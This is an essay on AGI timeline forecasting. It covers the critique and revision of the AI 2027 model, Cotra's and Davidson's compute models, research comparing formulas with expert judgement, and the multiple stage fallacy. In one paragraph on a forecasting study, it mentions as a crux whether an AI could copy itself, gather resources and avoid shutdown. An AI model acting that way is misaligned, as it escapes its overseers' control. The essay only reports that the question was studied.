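In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected mainly to the forecast's superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so the model would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon were a trillion years.

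A Reddit user had tried something like this with the actual code, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The cut amounts to about 36 doublings, which should add more than 13 years to the exponential runs. The starting horizon therefore affected the overall results, but it barely affected the superexponential runs.

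The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of the two forecasters' disagreement about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference would delay the superhuman coder by about 28 months with exponential growth, but by less than eight on the superexponential curve. A reader might spend a long time thinking about the threshold even though it has little effect on the forecast.

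Halving the 10% figure to 5% moves the infinite horizon from 45 months away to 90. Yet the original model held the figure fixed in every run, with little explanation of where it came from. Hobbhahn had found the same kind of gap in Cotra's model three years earlier. Its forecast displayed a lot of uncertainty but treated an influential growth parameter as known.

Titotal found the written arguments for the curve weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, which would make the trend look more superexponential. But shorter delays make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was, so correcting for them would slow the recent trend. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another argument was that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, but the forecasters themselves had doubted whether this applied to METR's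 measure.

The documentation for the second method described an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put the date when AI would match the best experts between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation code did not use that result. It used a range that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first said that the documentation left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought that most readers would assume the fitted curve was used in the forecast.

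The audit also compared two curves, each with three parameters, that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. In all, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

### How the authors replied

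Lifland and Kokotajlo answered titotal's critique in a comment within days. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors found, and said the critique would not significantly change their overall median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

The AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. By then it had dealt with the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small fixes of its own. With Lifland's parameters, the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

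One bug accounted for nine months of that. The model multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that rises from 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part of each number above 1, which gives 1.87. Titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. This gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools had been slowing research down.

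The forecasters had not run that test before publication. They had said that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, but not all of them read all of it, and presumably few checked the code. One outsider, working in spare time, found an error that a few lines of code could reveal.

They kept the superexponential curve. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point, if such an AI ever exists. It doesn't show when the speedup starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both.

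They replied to the nanosecond example that a user who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the ease of doubling depends on how capable an AI already is, so the whole curve should shift to the right. That is reasonable, but it weakens one of the standard arguments for publishing a model. The code accepted a new starting horizon without changing the doubling time, so a reader who changed only that number could get a meaningless result without warning.

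For the next version of the model, Lifland set the shape of the curve partly by intuition. He estimated how hard it would be for AI to progress between tasks of various lengths before checking what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling should take 7% less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. In the 2025 model, 7% would have put the infinite horizon 64 months away, and 30% would have put it 15 months away. He settled on a central value of 8%, partly because 30% fit past data badly.

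He did not call any of this strong evidence. But estimating blind makes it harder to pick a number for the date it produces, and writing down both answers shows other people how unstable the intuition is. Yudkowsky had worried that modellers adjust their informal parameters to fit a date they already find reasonable, and this procedure at least partly protects against that.

### Whether complexity informs readers or impresses them

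Yudkowsky had predicted that a long report full of alternative calculations would gain unearned authority with readers. Some of the history of *AI 2027* supports him. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and titotal suspected that it spread because it mixed a gripping story with serious-looking research. Nobody has tested this by showing some readers the story without the research, so titotal's explanation of why people were persuaded remains a guess.

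There is better evidence that the research looked more central to the story than it was. Lifland told AXRP that changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. A graph that the team shared widely did not come from the model. Its curve made each doubling 15% quicker than the last, while the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and Alexander both posted new METR results as evidence for the graph's curve.

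The authors apologised for the graph but pointed out that it had not exaggerated their case. Its curve predicted longer horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model did, so the same results would have looked more impressive next to the model's actual forecast.

In the discussion under the audit, one reader wrote that if a function is this sensitive to parameters chosen by feel, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". The reader had always given weight to the forecasters' intuitions, but felt misled about how much the modelling added to them. Another participant defended the forecast as a check that the team's expectations were consistent with reasonable assumptions, a much weaker role than a reader would guess from the charts.

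Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the parameters were partly intuitive. He hesitated because he feared that people outside his community would then dismiss a forecast he thought informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. By December 2025, the documentation included a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Cotra had put similar warnings in her first draft. They could not stop people from quoting the median alone, but anyone who opened the document would have known that the forecast relied partly on intuition.

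The modelling changed the forecasts of the people who built the model, in opposite directions. A year before publication, Lifland's median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. It moved earlier, to around 2031, after METR published its trend and he worked through the simple model. Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model.

The benefit to other readers depends on someone checking the model, which is hard. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had experimented with the code before the audit recalls finding superexponential growth suspicious and setting its probability to about zero. Sceptical readers should use public models this way, but this reader still missed how odd the curve was and several other problems that titotal reported. Most of the million visitors presumably never opened the code.

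People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz traced much of the dispute to how closely each calculation should match past data, and thought titotal sometimes demanded too much. The AI Futures Project holds that a model must include important processes even when data on them are scarce, because forecasters would otherwise adjust for them by intuition. Titotal replies that a complicated model needs evidence for its complications, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

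Both positions are defensible, but the nine-month bug favours publication. Kokotajlo's 2024 hunch about long tasks may have contained an equally large mistake, but no outsider could have found it, measured it and got it corrected. Outsiders can't check Yudkowsky's own timeline for such mistakes either. Almost everyone can miss a complicated model's most important assumption for a while, as the audit shows, but in a private judgement that assumption can stay hidden permanently.

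### Whether finding the disagreement narrows it

Finding the source of a disagreement is useful even if nobody changes their mind, but defenders of explicit models often hope that minds will change too. In the AI Futures Project's response, Kokotajlo describes discussing a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, with which he strongly disagreed. He went through the details and found that Sanders's median estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 needs. Kokotajlo told him that this was far too high. He remembers the discussion as productive and pleasant, but doesn't say that it brought their forecasts closer.

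The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such movement more systematically in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

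The participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group's views moved substantially towards the other's during the study.

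The two groups were closer on the broader question of how likely AI is to cause severe harm, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

The study's participants were a small group chosen because they disagreed, and they were forecasting catastrophe, not the date of AGI. They had no shared model whose parameters they could change, so the study doesn't directly test whether one would help. But it is evidence against the idea that intelligent people will converge once they have explained their views at length and agreed on what to watch.

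The argument over the AI 2027 model went much the same way. Titotal and the forecasters agreed fairly quickly about the bugs, the graph and the faulty argument about release dates, but they ended up further apart on superexponential growth, the assumption that affected the date most. Lifland gave it a 45% probability in the original model and had raised that to about 90% by the time of his AXRP interview.

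## Experiments comparing formulas, decomposition and expert judgement

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, so the audits of published models can't show whether forecasters do better with a model or without one. In other fields, psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s, using questions whose answers later became known, such as which patients were psychotic, which students would earn good grades and which firms would go bankrupt.

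### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of experts and formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Both used facts such as test scores and grades. The experts combined these facts by judgement, while a formula gave each one a fixed weight and added them up. Meehl concluded that the formulas generally predicted better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) searched the literature and found no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same information.

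One of Dawes's examples concerns 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, whose teachers rated them some years after admission. A formula that used a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings, where 0 means a useless prediction and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, but this figure covers only 23 of the students because the committee had kept changing its scale. The formula did better than the committee, but neither predicted well, which Dawes thought was typical of the field.

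Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 comparisons of formulas and expert judgement from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on how the researchers counted, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were close. Experts did relatively worse when they also had information from an interview with the person, which suggests that richer information can make predictions less accurate when people combine it intuitively.

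### Why a copy of an expert can beat the expert

Researchers can also build a formula without knowing any outcomes. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, they collect an expert's predictions for many cases, estimate statistically how much weight the expert seems to give each fact, and then use a formula with those weights in place of the expert. The formula contains no information that the expert lacks, yet it usually predicts better than the expert does.

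Dawes lists correlations with the true outcome from five studies:

| Task | Experts or other judges | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
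| Later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The usual explanation is that formulas are more consistent than experts. An expert who sees the same file twice may judge it differently because of tiredness, distraction or the file that came before, and a formula removes that noise. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) also emphasises that a formula modelled on an expert's judgements applies the expert's rules the same way every time.

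The column of random weights complicates this explanation. For each task, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only whether each fact raised or lowered the prediction, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. These formulas did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than both. The experts' sense of how much each fact mattered therefore added little, and their useful knowledge was which facts to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

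A study of Hodgkin's disease separated doctors' skill at observing relevant features from their skill at combining them. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas fitted to experts' judgements outperform the experts. In that study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the formulas 72%. Another researcher then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and found that most of the formulas did better than the officers they were fitted to. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was 80% accurate on its own.

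### How much of this helps a model of AGI

These results give limited support to Cotra's model against Yudkowsky, because the formulas Meehl had in mind got their weights from many past outcomes. Dawes reports that a modeller needs 15 or 20 past cases for each variable in a formula before fitted weights reliably beat equal ones, and there are no past cases of AGI arriving.

Fitting to outcomes doesn't fully explain why formulas beat experts, because formulas with equal weights, which nobody fitted to outcomes, beat them too. Dawes recommended such formulas when the outcome can't be measured, such as when a university wants to predict how fulfilling a student's career will be. So the research gives a little support to writing down the factors and combining them by rule, even when the weights are guesses.

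The support is limited because the formulas only had to rank people, which is easier than forecasting a date. A university with ten places needs to know which ten applicants are best, and a formula that overstates everyone's grades by the same amount will still choose the right ten. Its correlation with the true grades will not change either. But a timeline estimates a single date, so a constant error of twenty years would ruin it.

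Formulas that add up their facts also give similar results when the weights are somewhat wrong. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.8. A wrong growth rate changes the date in Cotra's model much more, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Someone could try to bootstrap Yudkowsky's judgement instead of replacing it. They would need his forecasts for many imaginary situations with different amounts of computation, algorithms and test results, and could then try to infer how he weighted these factors. This would at least show whether his intuitions were consistent. But Armstrong notes that most research on bootstrapping compares many cases at a single point in time and does not follow a quantity over the years, so there is less evidence that it would improve a forecast of this kind.

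### When experience trains intuition

The studies of formulas mostly test people on tasks that nobody does very well. The psychologist Gary Klein spent his career studying people with impressive intuitions. He found that experienced fire commanders rarely compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem.

Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, spent several years with Klein looking for the source of their disagreement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough for available signs to predict what happens next, and when the person has had a good opportunity to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe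 a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

Chess players meet both conditions. The rules never change, and players usually see the consequences of a bad move within a few turns. Fire commanders largely meet them too, since buildings burn in regular ways and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but the market isn't regular enough. Other traders have already acted on any obvious sign, so the news that moves prices next is mostly unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as the prices of individual stocks. They also warned that people who succeed by luck in such fields come to believe they are skilled, and that confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is right.

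AGI timing meets both conditions poorly. There may be regularities in how AI develops, but AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can learn from repeated cases which signs come before it. Someone who named a date in 2000 may also have waited decades to find out how accurate it was. Yudkowsky says that he has learned from past surprises, but he had few of them, they came years apart, and he decided for himself what lesson to draw from each. By contrast, the people who guessed the values of ellipses heard the right answer after every guess, and they reached a correlation of 0.84, by far the best for human judges in the table above.

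Lack of feedback also counts against the judgements in Cotra's model. When she gave the medium-horizon anchor 30% of the weight, she had no more feedback on that sort of choice than Yudkowsky had on his own judgements. Her spreadsheet let other people see the weight she chose, but it didn't train the intuition behind it.

Forecasters can practise on many smaller questions that are answered quickly, such as what score an AI will reach on a certain test next year. However, Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others, and may not know which parts those are. Someone who is good at forecasting next year's test scores might have no special insight into what has to happen between high scores and AGI.

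### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock studied the kind of forecasting that looks most like AGI timing. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether a country's government would change or its economy would grow faster. Their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue, beat the experts, and statistical models did better still. The finding about experts with one big theory, which Yudkowsky thought people had misread, comes from the same study.

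Tetlock's extrapolation rules worked on quantities that people had already measured for years, but a forecaster of AGI has to choose among several things to extrapolate. A rule that next year will be like this year predicts that AGI won't arrive, and it will be right every year until AGI does. A rule that computation will keep growing at its recent rate gives no date until somebody decides how much computation is enough, and Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about that step.

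The later tournaments showed that judgement can improve. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, ran a contest in forecasting world events, and most of the questions had answers within a year. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of thousands of volunteers. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the team beat the official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and the superforecasters, the team's best performers, remained accurate from one year to the next.

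The volunteers received frequent scores and had the chance to revise their forecasts, which Tetlock's earlier experts mostly lacked. The organisers also combined the volunteers' probabilities by formula, giving better forecasters more weight and then pushing the average towards 0% or 100%. They pushed the average because people who reach the same view from different evidence have more evidence together than any one of them has alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give the example of a group forecast of 30% that the formula would cut to 15% or 10%. They suggest that people who read several essays on AGI should adjust in the same way. This is risky because AGI forecasters' estimates are rarely independent.

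The skill shown in the tournaments may not last over longer periods. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell close to chance on questions five years out, and Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 55. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days. About three in ten finished by the date they had thought most likely.

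When the researchers asked students to think aloud, most described their plans for the current project and few mentioned how earlier ones had gone. In another experiment, students who had to connect their past experience to the current task lost most of their optimism. Remembering the past without making that connection didn't reduce optimism. This is good evidence for using an outside view when a person has finished many similar tasks.

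Most people who forecast AGI are not building it, so it is less clear that they share the bias. Buehler and his colleagues found that people predicting when someone else would finish tended to guess too late. AI developers are more like the students, because they are predicting their own work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, many from the heads of car and technology companies. They mark all 27 predictions whose dates had passed by 2023 as too optimistic. They chose the predictions themselves, and note that some would count as correct if test programmes and pilot taxi services were enough. Even so, the list is a reason to add some time to the dates an AI company announces for its own progress. It can't be used to work out how much time to add to a forecast by Cotra or Yudkowsky, who had no product to finish.

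### Breaking an estimate into parts

Cotra combined estimates of several quantities instead of guessing the date directly. Psychologists call this decomposition. For example, someone who doesn't know how many haircuts a country's barbers give each year can estimate the population and the number of haircuts per person, then multiply. Psychologists have tested this method on quantities that researchers can look up.

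MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helps only when the answer is very large and people are very unsure of it. They reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind, but not on six others. They then ran experiments on ten new problems, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Decomposition again helped with large and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

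By this standard, Cotra chose a good place to use decomposition, because nobody has a feel for a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP. Forecasters have a better feel for the final date, which most already put within a century or so. In a 2001 review, MacGregor advised people to decompose only when they can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and warned that errors do more damage if they all point the same way. Some of Cotra's parts easily meet the first condition, such as the price of computation, for which she had decades of data. The horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty, does not obviously meet it.

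Decomposition is harder when the parts are probabilities. In the haircut example, a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low. But no probability can exceed 100%, so adding a step to a chain can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In his 2016 Facebook post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

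Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They do not properly imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. If Trump had already won four times, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the later stages were easier than they had looked.
- They overlook other routes, so that a stage on the list may not be necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities. A person who avoids saying 95% for fear of sounding overconfident will drive the product towards zero just by adding stages.

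A made-up case shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose AGI has to pass ten stages, and AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each stage has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 26% chance if it is hard. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would give any single stage 58%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%. But the true chance is about 17%, which is half of 0.9¹⁰ plus a negligible amount for the hard case. The multiplication is valid, but 58% is right only for the first stage. To get 17%, the forecaster has to raise the probability after each success, from 58% to 76%, then 85%, then 88%, and about 90% from there on.

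Trump's success is only one case, and Yudkowsky admits that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. In the post, he also attacks Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. Christiano later asked for the same kind of evidence about "the trick that never works", and the post doesn't provide it.

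Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk of AI seeking power multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, objected that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. This is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six, and Carlsmith's figure lay between them. Soares also made quick estimates of his own and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, although his views had not changed in between.

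Soares proposed building a chain for the opposite conclusion as well, a check that any forecaster could run with little effort. Someone might say that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are careful (60%), which multiply to 22.5%. If the same person also accepts 5% for catastrophe, more than 70% is unaccounted for, and at least one of the chains must be wrong.

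Carlsmith replied in the same comments that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that you will win the lottery, then be attacked by a shark and struck by lightning, is tiny, and a forecaster should multiply the probabilities to see that. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one hidden cause affects several steps, it should become its own step. For example, Silver could have asked how likely Trump was to be a really effective campaigner. Carlsmith also doubted that Soares's survival chain was fair, since people might survive without all three conditions.

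Carlsmith's position seems mathematically better, and it is easy to follow in the made-up case above because naming the hidden cause immediately gives the right answer. But it relies heavily on what he calls "discriminating taste", since a forecaster has to judge where the question naturally divides into parts.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the method directly to timelines in an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, whose estimate of the computation needed had surprised Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI. Their strict criteria required that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, robot bodies included, and that companies were using it on a large scale. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

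Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The third column is an added test that raises each probability by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Step | By 2043 | Ten points higher | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 50% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 26% | 75% |
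| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 56% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.3%** | **41%** |

Few people could defend choosing 60% over 70% as the probability that an algorithm will be invented, yet raising every step by ten points makes the final estimate almost six times larger. Lowering every step by ten points reduces it to 0.03%, and moving every step halfway to 100% raises it to 12%. The published estimate is equivalent to ten steps of 58% each, while ten steps of 79% would give about 10%.

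The essay invites readers to try their own numbers, and argues that they will struggle to get far above 10%. Removing the two steps about algorithms and learning and all five about derailment still gives only 4%, because running costs, robots and chips remain. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on pessimism about politics, though the remaining steps could still be wrong. The running-cost step alone divides the answer by six, and it relies on a biological anchor, an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. The essay allows for wide uncertainty around this estimate, but it is at least a thousand times larger than anything in the range that Cotra took from Carlsmith.

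Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the objection to long chains and discussed Silver's mistake. They say they did estimate each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and that they would otherwise have given a much lower probability of enough chip factories. They also thought that success could make later steps harder. A country that sees a rival invent AGI might start a war, and frightened voters might demand regulation. Conditioning on earlier success therefore doesn't always raise the probabilities the way it did in the made-up case. They offer the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high answer. It does show that, but it is weak evidence of whether they raised the 2043 figures enough.

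How soon the algorithms arrive does seem to be a hidden common cause of the steps in the table. If they came in 2028, companies would have fifteen years to train the systems, build robots and make chips, and there would be less time beforehand for a war to intervene. The essay advises people who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. Following Carlsmith's advice, the essay should have made the arrival date of the algorithms a step with several possible values, each with its own chain.

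In the EA Forum comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader compared the estimate to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the grounds that each of the five has to be above average. The right answer is about a half, since a very good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. In the same way, far better algorithms could make up for slow progress in chips. Sanders answered that the essay's probabilities did take this into account, and defended the result by saying that it is "precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". That is close to the third mistake on Yudkowsky's list, because uncertainty about whether steps are hard is not by itself evidence that they will fail.

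An appendix to the essay shows how much the forecast depends on framing. It lists twenty ways AGI might fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways it might succeed, which would suggest a starting guess of 9%. It then concedes that a list of twenty ways to succeed and two ways to fail would suggest 91%.

The reader on the EA Forum added that evidence of the method working in practice would outweigh all these objections, and asked about Sanders's record. Sanders had finished in the top 15 of a technology forecasting contest with about 10,000 sign-ups, though most of them did not stay active. He said he wouldn't put too much weight on this result. He remembered questions about how efficient a new solar cell would be by a given date and whether Amazon would offer delivery by drone.

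## How the explicit models have fared against events

It is too early to judge the dates these models forecast. At the end of 2026, transformative AI in Cotra's sense has clearly not arrived, and people disagree about whether AGI has, partly because they define it differently. In the comments on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that chatbots already count as AGI in the older sense because they can attempt many kinds of tasks without special training for each. Another replied that AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so "as smart as humans" may never describe it.

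AGI arriving by 2031 would not refute Cotra's model, which gives that outcome a 10% chance. A forecaster who had said 50% would have given it five times the probability, but in a single case that is only modest evidence in favor of the forecaster over the model.

Until AGI arrives, people can check a model's inputs against later measurements, and check what it implied about the years before AGI against what happened. They can also rerun the model with the measured inputs to see what date it gives. There is no actual arrival date to compare that with yet, so the rerun shows only whether the corrected model agrees with other forecasts.

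### The inputs of the 2020 model

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes its comparison of inputs from a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra's model, and of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Both models were close on spending and the price of computation. For example, Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

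Both models greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They used a yearly gain in training efficiency of about 1.3 times, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. They also left out the growing length of training runs, so computation grew somewhat faster than they projected.

The table recalculates the waiting time for twelve orders of magnitude, counted from 2020, using measured growth rates instead of the assumed ones. The assumed growth in computation is the assumed total, 3.6, divided by 1.3.

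| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (assumed) | 1.3 (assumed) | 3.6 | 22 years | 2042 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (assumed) | 4.7 | 18 years | 2038 |
| 2.8 (assumed) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.3 | 13 years | 2033 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 12 years | 2032 |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth, on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the figure for algorithms alone brings the forecast date forward by eight or nine years, compared with about four for computation alone.

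Cotra's main source, the study of image classifiers, implied a gain of 1.7 times a year, which she lowered. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier of AI. Cotra therefore adjusted the figure in the wrong direction, but this caused less than half of the error. If she had used 1.7, the wait would still have been 18 years.

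The 12-year answer also depends on a second correction, to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms could cut the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. At an improvement of 1.3 times a year, algorithms would take 26 years to reach that limit, so it doesn't affect the original calculation. At 3.0 times a year, they reach it in a little over six years, or about now. If the rate were raised but the limit kept, algorithms would provide three orders of magnitude and computation would have to provide the other nine. That would take 16 years at the measured growth in computation and 20 at the assumed growth. Alexander's conclusion that one wrong parameter can ruin a whole project fits this case only if the speed and limit of algorithmic progress count as one parameter.

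### Davidson's model with corrected inputs

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to Cotra's framework. In his model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research and attracts more investment, which brings better AI sooner. He tracked the share of economic tasks that AI could do, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. He set the requirement for doing all of them at 10³⁶ FLOP, in line with Cotra's report. He estimated that going from 1% of tasks to 100% would require effective compute to grow by about six orders of magnitude. According to Alexander, the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

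Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030. In Crox's recalculation, the new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from about 2040, the original model's central date, to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Crox got this lower requirement by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then adding the remaining distance on Davidson's scale. He admitted the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and considered values from 1% to 10%. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. He then let growth slow in some scenarios. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035.

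The 2030 date therefore depends on a new judgement about how far AI still had to go, as well as on corrected growth rates in Davidson's model. Crox made that judgement after seeing what the systems of 2024 could do.

### One bad input, or the growth of knowledge

Alexander thinks this record is encouraging for explicit models. More computation kept producing better AI at a measurable rate, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky had expected new approaches that a multiplier on computation couldn't describe, and by February 2026 Alexander saw none. He counted only two breaks in the long-run trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. The length of tasks that AI could do began growing faster around 2024, when developers let models use much more computation while answering, but Cotra's model didn't track task length.

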